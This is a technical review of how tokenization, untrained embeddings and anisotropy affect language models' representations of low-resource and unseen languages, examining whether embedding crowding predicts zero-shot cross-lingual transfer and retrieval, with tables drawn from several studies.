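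Unknown tokens crowd sentence embeddings by simple arithmetic. Suppose that a share $q$ of a sentence's $L$ tokens are unknown tokens, which all have the same vector. Suppose also that the other tokens have vectors of the same length, perpendicular to that vector and to one another. The average cosine between mean-pooled sentences is then

$$A \approx \frac{q^2}{q^2 + (1-q)/L}$$

For sentences of 20 tokens, this is 0.95 when 60% of the tokens are unknown and 0.996 when 93% are. The calculation applies only to the input embeddings, because position and context change the vectors in later layers. But if two sentences have the same number of tokens and all of them are unknown, the model receives the same input for both, so every layer computes the same hidden states.

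The problem is easy to miss in token counts. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (Churchill and Skiena, 2026) compared ten tokenizers on translated FLORES sentences. The table gives the average token count relative to English for four of them.

| Language | Script | mBERT | T5 | Mistral 7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | Latin | 1.30 | 3.72 | 2.98 | 1.50 |
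| Chinese (simplified) | Chinese | 1.42 | 0.29 | 1.64 | 1.26 |
| Hebrew | Hebrew | 1.43 | 1.30 | 3.47 | 1.49 |
| Yiddish | Hebrew | 2.69 | 1.69 | 4.82 | 2.04 |
| Bengali | Bengali | 1.90 | 1.39 | 5.01 | 1.72 |
| Amharic | Ge'ez | 0.71 | 1.22 | 6.64 | 5.91 |
| Shan | Burmese | 0.49 | 0.72 | 12.65 | 8.10 |

T5's value for Chinese is below 1 because its tokenizer cannot represent most Chinese characters. The tokenizer merges a run of unknown characters into one unknown token, and Chinese has no spaces to interrupt the run, so a whole clause can shrink to a single token. Churchill and Skiena interpret the values below 1 as efficiency and suppose that T5's vocabulary includes many Chinese characters. But a Chinese character takes three bytes in UTF-8, the standard encoding of text, and by their own count T5's vocabulary contains only ten characters of that size. The low values for Amharic and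 Shan in mBERT probably have a similar cause, because its tokenizer replaces a whole word if it cannot represent one of the characters.

A related language in a known script should suffer little from this, apart from words with unusual letters. Any language in a new script should collapse almost completely, even a related one, because the model has no access to the words it shares with the pretraining languages. However, this applies only to models whose tokenizers have an unknown token. GPT-4o, Llama 3 and most other recent models fall back on bytes instead.

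### Words broken into characters or bytes

Byte fallback preserves the text but makes it very long. Vocabularies cover few scripts well. In *GlotScript*, Kargaran, Yvon and Schütze (2023) examined the vocabularies of ten models and found at least one token for 92 of the 161 scripts in Unicode 15. GPT-4's vocabulary covered only 18. GPT-4's tokenizer used 1,983 tokens for the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in English and 20,071 in Sinhala. The highest ratio Churchill and Skiena found was in GPT-2, where Shan took 19 times as many tokens as English.

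Bytes make sentences look alike because the same few tokens recur in all of them. Let $c$ be the probability that two tokens drawn at random from different sentences are the same. If different tokens have perpendicular vectors of equal length, the average cosine between mean-pooled sentences of $L$ tokens is about

$$A \approx \frac{c}{c + (1-c)/L}$$

If $c$ is 0.01 and $L$ is 25 for English, the average cosine is 0.20. In UTF-8, each character in the main block of the Burmese script takes three bytes, and the first is always the same. If the tokenizer splits Shan into single bytes, this byte makes up a third of every sentence, so $c$ is at least 1/9. For a sentence of 400 bytes, the average cosine is then at least 0.98. The byte embeddings are perfectly spread out in this example, so the high cosine comes entirely from repetition and pooling.

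Unlike with unknown tokens, the small remaining differences between sentences are real, and a model can learn to use them. Its layers could recombine the bytes into characters and words, and Churchill and Skiena present some evidence that they do. They gave Llama 3.2 1B new single tokens for characters its tokenizer normally splits, and tried several ways of choosing the new embeddings without training. For each sentence, they compared the mean-pooled final hidden states before and after the change.

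When they chose each new embedding by finding the most similar existing token among the input embeddings, the sentence embeddings before and after had an average cosine of only 0.06 in Amharic and 0.19 in Shan. When they compared final hidden states instead, the averages rose to 0.62 and 0.60. They take this as a sign that the model forms suitable representations for such characters in its layers. The evidence is weak, because the other ten languages gained little or nothing. The method also assumes that the model's training data contained the language, so the result may not apply to a script the model never learned to assemble.

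The effect should be small for a related language in a known script. Its words break into more pieces than its better-covered relative's, but most of the pieces are ordinary fragments. Yiddish, which shares a script with Hebrew, takes about 40% more tokens than Hebrew with the Mistral 7B and GPT-4o tokenizers. For an unrelated language in a new script, the average cosine similarity between sentences should rise sharply because its sentences repeat many of the same tokens. It should rise further because longer sentences look more alike after mean pooling.

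### Tokens with little or no training

A vocabulary can also contain whole tokens that hardly ever appear in the training text. Their input embeddings depend on whether the model ties them to the output embeddings. In an untied model, the random starting directions of absent tokens are meaningless but almost perpendicular to one another, so a language made up of such tokens would start out less crowded than English. In a tied model, the push on rare tokens also moves their input embeddings, so they are crowded together before the first layer.

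In an experiment about how children learn words, Cacioli (2026), *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction*, examined hidden states for words that never occurred in training. Cacioli trained small Transformers with 3.4 to 25.6 million parameters on sentences containing invented words, such as "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing". Each of 32 nouns always appeared with the same shape word, while the words for colour and texture varied. Eight other nouns never appeared in training.

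In layer 6, the hidden states of different trained nouns had an average cosine similarity of 0.728, while those of the eight novel nouns averaged about 0.999. When Cacioli replaced the novel nouns' embeddings with those of trained nouns, the average fell to 0.735. The collapse therefore came from the untrained embeddings, not from the way the layers process them.

The replacement was almost certain to have this effect. A model identifies a word only by its embedding, so it processes a novel noun with a trained noun's embedding exactly as it would the trained noun. The more informative result is that the novel nouns were nearly identical before the replacement, since random embeddings would differ. Cacioli writes that these embeddings were never updated, but the models had tied embeddings and used a version of Adam, so training did change them by lowering the novel nouns' probability as wrong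 answers. This would explain why the nouns moved together, although Cacioli did not measure the embeddings directly.

The average cosine between novel and trained nouns was 0.821. If the trained nouns have an average cosine of 0.728 with one another, no vector can have an average cosine with them above about $\sqrt{0.728} = 0.85$. The novel nouns are close to this maximum, so they lie near the average direction of the trained nouns. The models seem to have represented each novel noun as a generic noun, with nothing to distinguish it from the others.

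The models also performed at chance when they had to choose the shape of a novel noun. This is not evidence that crowding harms performance, because the training text contained no information about those shapes and even perfectly distinct vectors would not have helped.

The experiment tested only eight novel nouns, in tiny models with vocabularies of about 330 tokens and sentences that followed a few templates, so its results may not carry over to a whole language. The novel nouns appeared among familiar words, whereas in an unseen language the surrounding words are unfamiliar too, which could make the collapse worse. But few unseen languages consist of untrained tokens, because most share their script, and therefore their word fragments, with languages in the pretraining data. The experiment shows that untrained tokens can cause a collapse, but not how many real languages this affects.

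Large models contain untrained tokens, because developers often build the tokenizer from different text than the model is trained on. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, developed ways to find them. In untied models, weight decay shortens the input vectors of tokens that never occur, so a very short vector may mean the token is untrained. In tied models, they compare each token's embedding with those of tokens known to be unused. They then check suspected tokens by asking the model to repeat them, which it often cannot do if they are under-trained. They found such tokens in a wide range of models. The comparison with unused tokens works only if unused tokens lie close together, which suggests that the common push operates in large models too. But under-trained tokens are a small part of the vocabulary, and many are fragments of code or user names rather than words of a neglected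 language.

### A simulated low-resource language

Turumtaev (2025), in *Stop Jostling*, tested whether the push on rare tokens harms a low-resource language. He trained a very small model (800,000 parameters, with tied embeddings) to predict the next character in Shakespeare's texts, which contain 65 different characters. In a random 2% of the training sequences, he replaced each character with a copy that had its own token and embedding. The copies form a simulated low-resource language with the same words and grammar as English but no tokens in common with it. Its rarest character was expected to occur 0.02 times in one pass through the text, or about 0.1 times in the whole training run, so it probably never occurred.

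Turumtaev split the gradient of each embedding into useful updates, from contexts where the character occurs, and the push from contexts where it is a wrong answer. For the 14 rarest characters of the simulated language, the push was larger on average than the useful updates combined. After training, the language's embeddings pointed in similar directions. The copy of "a" had a cosine of 0.86 with the copy of "i", whereas the original "a" had a cosine of only 0.38 with its closest neighbour.

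His remedy, a form of adaptive negative sampling, exempts a token from the push when the model already considers it unlikely. Each training step works as follows:

1. The model computes a score (a logit) for every token, as usual.
2. The method subtracts a fixed margin from the score of the correct token to get a threshold.
3. It sets every score below the threshold to minus infinity, which gives those tokens a probability of zero.
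4. It computes cross-entropy over the remaining tokens. The excluded tokens have a gradient of zero, so they get no push.

With a margin of 1, the method excludes every token whose probability is less than $e^{-1}$, or 37%, of the correct token's. If the correct token has a probability of 0.4 and the others have 0.3, 0.2, 0.08 and 0.02, the threshold is 0.147. The method still pushes the tokens at 0.3 and 0.2, but not the last two.

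A token's embedding still moves a little when its gradient is zero, because the optimiser AdamW also applies an average of earlier gradients. To prevent this, Turumtaev stored each embedding as a separate parameter in some runs, so that AdamW skips it when it has no new gradient. The table compares the main results, which are all for the simulated language except those in the second column.

| Training | Accuracy, original language | Accuracy | Perplexity | Perplexity at best temperature | Partition score |
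|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tied, ordinary loss | 0.519 | 0.315 | 10.65 | 10.63 | 0.42 |
| Tied, simulated language only | – | 0.285 | 12.24 | 12.08 | 0.89 |
| Tied, penalty on cosines (CosReg) | 0.520 | 0.318 | 10.64 | 10.62 | 0.55 |
| Tied, margin 1 | 0.530 | 0.371 | 17.30 | 9.54 | 0.77 |
| Tied, margin 0.6, separate embeddings | 0.527 | 0.487 | 19.94 | 6.17 | 0.76 |
| Untied, ordinary loss | 0.524 | 0.373 | 8.82 | 8.79 | 0.54 |
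| Untied, margin 2 | 0.527 | 0.378 | 10.75 | 8.94 | 0.62 |

The best version raised accuracy in the simulated language from 0.315 to 0.487, close to the accuracy in the original language. Its raw perplexity got much worse because the method never pushes unlikely tokens far below the threshold, so together they take up a lot of probability. Sharpening the predictions with a lower temperature removes most of this excess probability, and perplexity is then 6.17 instead of 10.63.

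Less crowding does not in itself seem to explain these gains. The model trained only on the simulated language had the most evenly spread embeddings and the lowest accuracy, probably because its few training steps left the embeddings near their random starting points. The penalty on cosines spread the embeddings somewhat but hardly changed accuracy. The best version differs from the others in that its embeddings match up across the two languages. The nearest neighbour of the copied "a" was now the original "a", with a cosine of 0.69. With less of a push, the copies could apparently move close to their originals, so the model could apply what it had learned about the originals to the copies.

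Real languages have no such one-to-one match, so the benefit would probably be smaller. The benefit also depends on whether the model ties its input and output embeddings. Untying them raised accuracy to 0.373 without any change to the loss, and the method then added at most 0.006. The method is therefore more relevant to Gemma 3 or the smaller Qwen3 models, which have tied embeddings, than to Llama 3.1 8B, whose embeddings are untied.

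A language that is related to the pretraining languages and shares their script should have few untrained tokens, since its relatives use most of them. A language in a new script is at risk if the model ties its input and output embeddings and the vocabulary has tokens for that script that the training text hardly uses. If the vocabulary has no tokens for the script, the tokenizer falls back on byte tokens, which the model has at least partly learned from other scripts.

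### Scripts in XLM-R's vocabulary

Downey, Blevins and colleagues (2023), in *Embedding Structure Matters*, plotted XLM-R's token embeddings along their two strongest directions and found that they cluster by script. Latin tokens, Cyrillic tokens and the characters common to all scripts, such as digits, form distinct groups, while tokens of less frequent scripts lie closer together. Within each script, tokens that begin a word are grouped separately from those that continue one. The closeness of the less frequent scripts is consistent with the account that rare tokens are pushed in a common direction, but a plot of two dimensions out of 768 can make distant points look close.

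The model depends on these clusters to some extent. Downey and colleagues replaced XLM-R's vocabulary with smaller ones for particular languages, continued pretraining, and tested the results on labelling parts of speech and names. New embeddings that started at random points did poorly, but those that started at random points within their script's cluster did about as well as embeddings placed by a more complex method based on word similarity. A new token thus benefits from starting near other tokens in its script, even if its exact position among them is random. Unlike an unseen language in Latin or Cyrillic script, one in a new script lacks this advantage.

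Downey and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Muller and colleagues, which found that pretraining on a closely related language helps only if both languages use the same script. Converting text into the script of a related language that is well represented in the pretraining data can improve results considerably. Conversion changes the tokens but not the language, so part of a new script's disadvantage must come from the tokens. Better performance does not show, however, that the converted text's representations were less crowded.

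### Familiar tokens in unfamiliar combinations

Most of the languages that *Glot500* added to XLM-R use the Latin script, so unknown tokens, bytes and untrained embeddings affect them little. Their words consist of fragments the model has learned well from other languages, but in combinations it has never learned to interpret. If the model extracts little meaning from these combinations, the hidden states may be mostly generic, like the representation of the novel nouns. If the shared part of the hidden states and their individual variation are equally large, the average cosine between tokens is 0.5, and halving the variation raises it to 0.67.

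A language absent from pretraining could also have less anisotropic hidden states. In Ethayarajh's study of older English models, vectors were more anisotropic in the layers where they adapted more to context. If a model adapts the tokens of an unknown language less to context, their hidden states might stay closer to the input embeddings, which are usually more spread out.

The results for low-resource languages support the first possibility. In all six Llama and Qwen3 models that Meyer and Buys tested, the correlation between data size and average cosine between tokens is much stronger a quarter of the way through the network than in the input embeddings. The trend also holds among Latin-script languages alone. Most of the difference between these languages therefore seems to arise in the layers rather than in the vocabulary. Gemma 3 does not fit this explanation, because its average cosine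 at that depth is higher for languages with more data.

Han and colleagues found that removing the directions that distinguish one language from another did not improve retrieval in MetaCLIP-2. They argue that the narrow cone within each language is a separate problem, and that the shared part of the model's hidden states is therefore not simply a label for the language. This makes sense geometrically, since a direction that all languages share would survive the removal.

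*Glot500* reports performance figures, but no average cosines, for languages that XLM-R never deliberately included. The table shows how often the correct English translation of a Bible verse was among the ten most similar of 500 candidates. Picking ten candidates at random would succeed 2% of the time. All seven languages use the Latin script. Glot500-m is the paper's own model, made by training XLM-R further on text in these languages.

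| Language | Closest well-covered languages | XLM-R base | Glot500-m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gheg Albanian | Standard Albanian | 67.8 | 67.6 |
| Iban | Malay, Indonesian | 14.4 | 66.0 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | English | 13.6 | 66.8 |
| Papiamento | Spanish, Portuguese | 12.4 | 72.4 |
| Akan | none | 5.0 | 57.0 |
| Acehnese | Malay, Indonesian (distantly) | 4.4 | 53.4 |
| Achi | none | 2.6 | 25.4 |

A known script is not enough for accurate retrieval. XLM-R does well on Gheg, which is close to standard Albanian, but is near chance on Akan and Achi. It reaches only 13.6% even on Nigerian Pidgin, whose vocabulary is mostly English. The large version of XLM-R doesn't help either, scoring 4.6% on Acehnese and 4.2% on Akan. But retrieval accuracy doesn't measure crowding, because it would also be low if a language's sentences were well spread out but far from their English translations.

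A language in Latin script is split into almost the same tokens whether the pretraining data contains a little of it or none. The trend among low-resource languages should therefore continue to zero data without a sudden jump, and a closely related language in the data should soften the effect. When a language's script is also new to the model, having no data can change the input to repeated bytes or tokens with untrained embeddings. The low-resource trend is a poor predictor for these languages because 29 of the 30 languages it is based on are written in Latin script.

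## Does anisotropy predict zero-shot performance?

Across models, a high average cosine does not predict poor cross-lingual transfer. In a comparison of 21 models, the two families that transferred best were also among the most anisotropic. Within a single model the question is still open, because languages with more crowded vectors usually also have less pretraining data, and none of the studies discussed here separates the two effects.

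### Separating crowding from scarce data

Researchers can compare models to see whether more anisotropic ones do worse on the same languages. But the models also differ in size, architecture and training data, and any of these differences could hide an effect of anisotropy or make one appear where there is none. Researchers can also compare languages within a single model to see, for example, whether it does worse in Wolof than in French because its Wolof vectors are more crowded. The main confounder here is the amount of pretraining data in each language.

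Suppose that data size has a correlation of −0.9 with a language's average cosine and 0.9 with accuracy, and that crowding has no effect of its own. The average cosine and accuracy will still have a correlation of −0.81, the product of the two. A partial correlation is meant to remove this contribution:

$$r_{ca\cdot d} = \frac{r_{ca} - r_{cd}\,r_{ad}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{cd}^2)(1-r_{ad}^2)}}$$

Here $c$ is the average cosine, $a$ is accuracy and $d$ is data size. In the example, the partial correlation is zero, as expected.

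But the size of a public corpus is only a proxy for the true data size. If the proxy has a correlation of 0.9 with the true size, its correlations with the average cosine and accuracy are only −0.81 and 0.81. The partial correlation is then (−0.81 + 0.66)/(1 − 0.66), or about −0.45, so crowding appears to matter although it has no effect. Controlling for corpus size is necessary, but a correlation that remains afterwards does not prove that crowding affects accuracy.

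The average cosine may also vary too little independently of data size for its effect to be studied. In Llama 3.1 8B, data size and the final-layer average cosine have a rank correlation of −0.95, so data size leaves only about 10% of the variation in the average cosine unexplained. With so little variation left, thirty languages provide a weak test.

A convincing study would also control for fertility, script and the amount of pretraining data in related languages, since these can affect both geometry and performance. It would use translated test items, so that questions aren't easier in some languages than in others. Ideally, researchers would train the models themselves and vary the amount of text in one language while holding everything else constant.

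### Transfer in 21 models

Holmström and colleagues fine-tuned 21 models on five tasks in English and tested them in other languages. They averaged the scores over the languages in each task, then over the tasks, to get one transfer score per model. The table shows six of the models. *Local overlap* measures how much the languages mix in a model's vector space.

| Model | Average cosine between tokens | Components for 98% of variance | Local overlap | Transfer score |
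|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-560M | 0.86 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.95 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.99 | 3,477 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.90 | 1,702 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.99 | 2 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.99 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

Across these six models, the rank correlation between average cosine and transfer is 0.39, so the more anisotropic models did slightly better. Six models chosen as examples can't establish a trend, but they do show that models with the same average cosine can transfer very differently. OPT-6.7B has the lowest transfer score in the table and Qwen3-8B has the highest, although both have an average cosine of 0.99. Uneven variance does not predict poor transfer either, since Qwen3-8B and SmolLM3 transfer well with almost all their variance in two directions.

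Holmström and colleagues conclude that anisotropy is bad for some measurements of sharing but not for transfer itself, which is a stronger claim than their data support. Qwen3 was pretrained on about 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages, and OPT on 180 billion tokens, mostly in English. A difference of that size could outweigh any harm from crowding, and Qwen3 might transfer even better if its vectors were less crowded. The comparison does show that a high average cosine isn't enough to prevent good transfer.

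The average cosines in the table also come from different layers than the tasks use. For classification, Holmström and colleagues trained a new output layer on the last token's hidden state in the last layer. In BLOOM, OPT, Qwen3 and SmolLM3, the average cosine stays high through the middle layers and drops sharply in the last two.

### Local overlap between languages

The strongest predictor of transfer was interlingual local overlap (ILO), a measure that Wilie and colleagues introduced in 2025. Holmström and colleagues compute it as follows:

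1. They collect the hidden states of 10,000 tokens in each of ten languages at one layer.
2. For each token, they find the five other tokens with the highest cosine similarity.
3. A language's *bridge score* is the share of its tokens whose five neighbours include at least three other languages.
4. Its *reachability score* is the share of the nine other languages that appear among the neighbours of any of its tokens.
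5. The language's overlap is the harmonic mean of the two scores. Averaging over languages gives the overlap of the layer, and the highest value over all layers is the overlap of the model.

One neighbour among thousands of tokens is enough for a language to count as reachable, so the reachability score is probably close to 1 in most models. If the score is exactly 1, Qwen3-8B's overlap of 0.63 corresponds to a bridge score of about 0.46, which would mean that about 46% of its tokens have neighbours from at least three other languages. The same calculation gives 8% for OPT-6.7B.

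Local overlap depends on which vectors are closest, not on how close they are, so a direction that all tokens share has little effect on it. Subtracting the mean of all tokens changed a model's overlap by at most 0.010. The same subtraction changed overlap by up to 0.127 with mean-pooled sentence embeddings, in which the shared direction has more weight, and the changes were largest in the most anisotropic models. Local overlap does not measure whether neighbouring tokens have the same meaning.

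Holmström and colleagues compared local overlap with three other measures of sharing between languages:

- *GMM dominance* keeps only the principal components that hold 98% of the variance and fits a normal distribution to each language's tokens. The score is the share of tokens that fit another language's distribution better than their own.
- *Average neuron correlation* (ANC) takes each coordinate of the sentence embeddings and correlates its values across pairs of translations.
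- *Centered kernel alignment* (CKA) checks whether sentences that are similar in one language have translations that are similar in another.

| Measure | Correlation with transfer | Controlling for model size | Without OPT | Tasks with a significant correlation | Within-family p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local overlap | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 5 of 5 | 0.014 |
| ANC | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 5 of 5 | 0.40 |
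| GMM dominance | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 2 of 5 | 0.056 |
| CKA | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0 of 5 | 0.93 |

The last column comes from a test that shuffles transfer scores only among models of the same family. Families differ in training data and architecture, so a correlation across all 21 models could simply reflect that Qwen3 is better than OPT. Only local overlap passes this test, but its correlation with transfer is −0.10 within the XGLM family, compared with at least 0.90 in BLOOM, OPT and Qwen3.

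The 21 models come from only five families, so they provide less evidence than 21 independent models would. The correlation also doesn't show that local overlap improves transfer, because training on more diverse languages could raise both.

### Why measures based on variance fail

GMM dominance fails because its first step discards most of the space. In Qwen3, SmolLM3 and all but the smallest BLOOM model, two components hold 98% of the variance at the layer where the score peaks, although the original spaces have between 1,024 and 5,120 dimensions. The procedure keeps at least two components, so one might be enough to reach 98%.

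To find out what this step removes, Holmström and colleagues trained classifiers to identify a text's language from different parts of the space. At the layers with high dominance scores, a classifier using only the two retained directions did no better than chance, while one using the discarded directions was right 96 to 99% of the time. Tokens therefore seem to fit other languages' distributions because the retained directions contain no information about language.

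XGLM-4.5B's variance, by contrast, is spread over 1,702 components, and its dominance score is only 0.03, the same as OPT-6.7B's. By this measure, its languages share almost nothing, but it transfers much better than OPT and has far more local overlap.

Uneven variance causes these errors, not a high average cosine. OPT-6.7B has as high an average cosine as Qwen3-8B, but nothing collapses in the first step. Holmström and colleagues suggest that a shared direction inflates CKA, but their calculation first subtracts the mean of every coordinate, which removes any constant shared direction. Uneven variance is a more likely cause here too, because CKA gives more weight to directions with high variance. ANC standardises each coordinate and weights them all equally, which may be why it does better.

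### Relative distances and retrieval

Retrieval depends on cosine similarity more directly than transfer does, but a high average cosine does not necessarily make it fail. Suppose that two sentence embeddings have a common part of length $m$ and individual parts $a$ and $b$, both of length $r$ and perpendicular to the common part. Their cosine is

$$\frac{m^2 + r^2\cos(a,b)}{m^2+r^2}$$

A longer common part pushes all cosines towards 1 but keeps them in the same order. If $m^2$ is 99 and $r^2$ is 1, an unrelated sentence with $\cos(a,b)=0$ scores 0.990, and a translation with $\cos(a,b)=0.8$ scores 0.998. The difference is small, but search results depend only on which score is higher.

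The order can change when the individual parts differ in length. For example, if the individual parts of a query and its correct translation both have length 1 and have a cosine of 0.4 with each other, the translation scores 0.9940. A generic sentence with an unrelated individual part of length 0.1 scores 0.9949, so the search returns the wrong sentence. Without the common part, the scores would be 0.4 and 0. The common part is therefore most harmful when some sentences have much shorter individual parts than others.

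*From Transcription to Semantic Corpus Analysis* (de la Selle, 2026), a study of ancient languages, also shows the importance of relative distances. It tested how well encoders match sentences from Augustine's *De Trinitate* with the verses they quote or allude to in the Vulgate, the Latin Bible. For each encoder, de la Selle also computed a *margin*, which is the difference between the mean cosines of true and random pairs, divided by the standard deviation of the random pairs' cosines.

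| Encoder | Average cosine between sentences | Margin | Correct verse ranked first | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBerta, contrastive training | 0.26 | 6.0 | 61% | 0.87 |
| Multilingual-e5, fine-tuned on Latin pairs | 0.60 | 3.8 | 48% | 0.76 |
| SPhilBerta, fine-tuned on Latin pairs | 0.53 | 3.1 | 43% | 0.79 |
| LaBerta | 0.46 | 3.1 | 42% | 0.82 |
| LaBerta, reconstruction training | 0.67 | 3.2 | 40% | 0.90 |
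| SPhilBerta | 0.51 | 2.6 | 39% | 0.77 |
| Multilingual-e5 | 0.83 | 2.6 | 37% | 0.73 |
| LaBSE | 0.60 | 1.7 | 30% | 0.70 |

The rank correlation with retrieval was −0.62 for the average cosine and 0.90 for the margin. With only eight encoders, about one random ordering in ten would produce a correlation at least as far from zero as −0.62, and De la Selle treats both figures as descriptive only. LaBSE and the fine-tuned multilingual-e5 have the same average cosine, but the fine-tuned model ranks the correct verse first far more often.

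The margin's success is to be expected, because it almost measures retrieval itself. A verse ranks first if its cosine with the sentence is higher than every other verse's, and the margin measures how far the cosines of true pairs are above those of random pairs. If random cosines follow a normal distribution, a true pair 3.1 standard deviations above the mean scores higher than 99.9% of random pairs. In a collection of 30,000 verses, about 29 would still score higher than the correct one. At 6 standard deviations, there would almost never be a higher-scoring verse.

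The most useful comparison is between the three versions of LaBerta, a model for Latin. *Reconstruction training* teaches the model to rebuild a sentence from the embedding of a damaged copy. This raised the average cosine from 0.46 to 0.67, but retrieval fell by only two percentage points, within sampling error. *Contrastive training* encodes each sentence twice with small random changes, pulls the two embeddings together and pushes those of other sentences away. It lowered the average cosine and greatly improved retrieval.

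The detection score is the probability that a sentence with a biblical reference has a higher-scoring best match than one without. The version with the highest average cosine did best on this task. So greater crowding did not harm LaBerta on either task, though these comparisons don't isolate crowding, because each kind of training changes much more than the average cosine.

Exposure to Latin is also a confounder for the correlation of −0.62. LaBSE and multilingual-e5 were trained mostly on modern languages, while LaBerta specialises in Latin. The general encoders' limited exposure could explain both their high average cosines and their poor retrieval before fine-tuning.

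### Tasks that do not need isotropy

Some tasks may not benefit from isotropy at all. *Is Anisotropy Truly Harmful?* (Ait-Saada and Nadif, 2023) studied text clustering, which groups texts without labelled examples. More isotropic embeddings do not necessarily lead to better clusters, according to the summary of its result in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025). This makes sense for algorithms such as k-means, which use the distances between vectors, because adding the same vector to every embedding can raise the average cosine without changing these distances.

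The result does not necessarily extend to low-resource languages, though. Sorting texts by topic requires only coarse differences, whereas retrieval requires distinguishing a correct translation from many similar sentences. A language could have enough individual variation for topic sorting but not for retrieval.

*Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* makes the stronger argument that isotropy conflicts with clusters and with the objectives of linear classifiers. It measures cluster quality by the silhouette score, which is high when points are much closer to their own cluster than to the nearest other one. For example, points with a variance of 1 in each of 100 uncorrelated dimensions are isotropic. Moving a random half of them by +10 along one axis and the other half by −10 raises the variance along that axis to 101, lowers the participation ratio from 100 to 3.9, and lowers IsoScore from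 1 to 0.03. A classifier could then separate the two halves almost perfectly.

The average cosine in this example is still about 0, because the two groups lie on opposite sides of the origin. Good clusters therefore conflict with a high IsoScore but not with a low average cosine. This conflict weakens as the number of clusters grows. In $d$ dimensions, $d+1$ equally large clusters can lie at equal distances from one another, and their centres then have the same variance in every direction. With only seven topics, as in the topic classification task that Holmström and colleagues used, the centres can differ along at most six directions.

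*Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* cites several studies in which greater isotropy improved similarity judgements and retrieval. It concludes that the best level of isotropy may depend on the task. A single correlation between anisotropy and zero-shot performance could therefore combine tasks on which anisotropy has opposite effects.

### Comparisons between languages

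For nine languages other than English, Holmström and colleagues also correlated each language's local overlap with its average transfer score within each model. The correlation was positive in 20 of 21 models, with a median of 0.68. Across all 189 combinations of model and language, the correlation was 0.73 after controlling for each model's overall transfer, and 0.70 after also controlling for the fragments that a language's vocabulary shares with English.

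ANC gave similar results when they measured it between each language and English, the language of the fine-tuning data. The correlation was 0.67 after the same two controls, but only 0.46 when they averaged ANC over a language's pairings with all the others. A language's position relative to English thus seems to matter for transfer. The average cosine within a language does not measure this position, because a language's sentences could be widely spread but far from their English translations, or crowded together but close to them.

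This analysis comes closest to having the controls needed, but it does not control for pretraining data size, and it tests measures of sharing rather than the average cosine. All ten languages (Arabic, Chinese, English, French, German, Japanese, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish and Turkish) are well resourced in general. Holmström and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether their conclusions hold for languages with little pretraining data.

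Not all of these languages were well represented in every model, however. BLOOM's developers chose 46 languages for its training corpus, and German, Japanese, Russian and Turkish were not among them. Muennighoff and colleagues (2022), in *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning*, ran a language identifier over 1% of the corpus and found traces of all four. Japanese made up 0.54% of the sentences, German 0.21%, and Russian and Turkish 0.03% each.

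BLOOM did much worse in these four languages. On commonsense questions with five options, where guessing would give 20%, BLOOM-7.1B averaged 62% in the five intended languages other than English but 29% in German, Japanese and Russian. Qwen3-8B averaged 56% and 49% on the same two groups. The second group is therefore not much harder, and BLOOM's lack of exposure to those languages probably explains most of its gap. The same lack of exposure could lower local overlap, so part of the correlation within BLOOM may reflect which languages its developers included.

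Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned the largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, on many tasks in its 46 languages and tested the result, BLOOMZ, on new tasks. The next table compares it with mT0, a 13-billion-parameter model that had the same fine-tuning but was pretrained on both groups of languages. The values are average accuracies in percent with English instructions.

| Task | Chance | BLOOMZ, intended languages | BLOOMZ, other languages | mT0, same intended languages | mT0, same other languages |
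|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference (XNLI) | 33 | 53.0 | 45.7 | 48.2 | 48.5 |
| Cause and effect (XCOPA) | 50 | 72.5 | 54.3 | 81.4 | 72.7 |
| Story endings (XStoryCloze) | 50 | 81.7 | 61.6 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| Pronoun reference (XWinograd) | 50 | 60.1 | 56.0 | 70.5 | 70.8 |

BLOOMZ does worse in the other languages on every task, while mT0 has a large drop only on XCOPA. Missing pretraining data thus clearly hurts BLOOMZ's performance, but the model still beats chance, perhaps partly because its pretraining corpus contained traces of text in these languages. Thai made up only 0.006% of the sample, but that share of the whole corpus would be about 20 million tokens.

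Muennighoff and colleagues also checked whether a model could solve the inference task without understanding the language, by counting the character edits needed to turn one sentence in each pair into the other. In Thai, contradictory pairs needed only 2.5 more edits on average than pairs in which one sentence follows from the other. They considered this difference too small to explain the results.

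Either crowding or scarce data could explain BLOOMZ's results, and Muennighoff and colleagues did not compare the average cosines of the two groups of languages.

### The role of related languages

Performance in an unseen language also depends on which other languages a model has learned. In *Omnilingual SONAR*, Janeiro, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Meta's OmniSONAR, a sentence encoder for more than 4,200 language varieties, on progressively larger groups of languages. They tested these versions by matching Bible verses in 1,560 languages with their English translations.

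When they added languages in order of data size, the error rate on unseen low-resource languages fell by up to 20 percentage points, for instance from 60% to 40%. When they started with Indo-European languages and added the other families in groups, the error rate on families not yet included fell by only 2 to 5 points. They attribute the larger drop to training on languages related to the unseen ones, which share words and grammar with them. The two series also differed in how much data each step added, so relatedness may not explain the whole difference.

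In a separate analysis, they predicted search errors for 1,420 languages that they had added to an encoder for 200 languages. They shuffled one predictor at a time and measured how much the prediction error increased. The increase was largest for the amount of text in the language itself (6.9), followed by fertility (5.1) and the amount of text in the same language family (4.5). It was only 0.3 for the amount of text in the same script. Together, the predictors explained 92% of the variance.

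These languages were in the training data, so the analysis concerns languages with little data rather than none. Studies of anisotropy could still follow its approach and add each language's average cosine as a predictor. If that improved the predictions, crowding would provide information that data size, fertility and related languages don't. Otherwise, there would be little reason to think that crowding matters separately.

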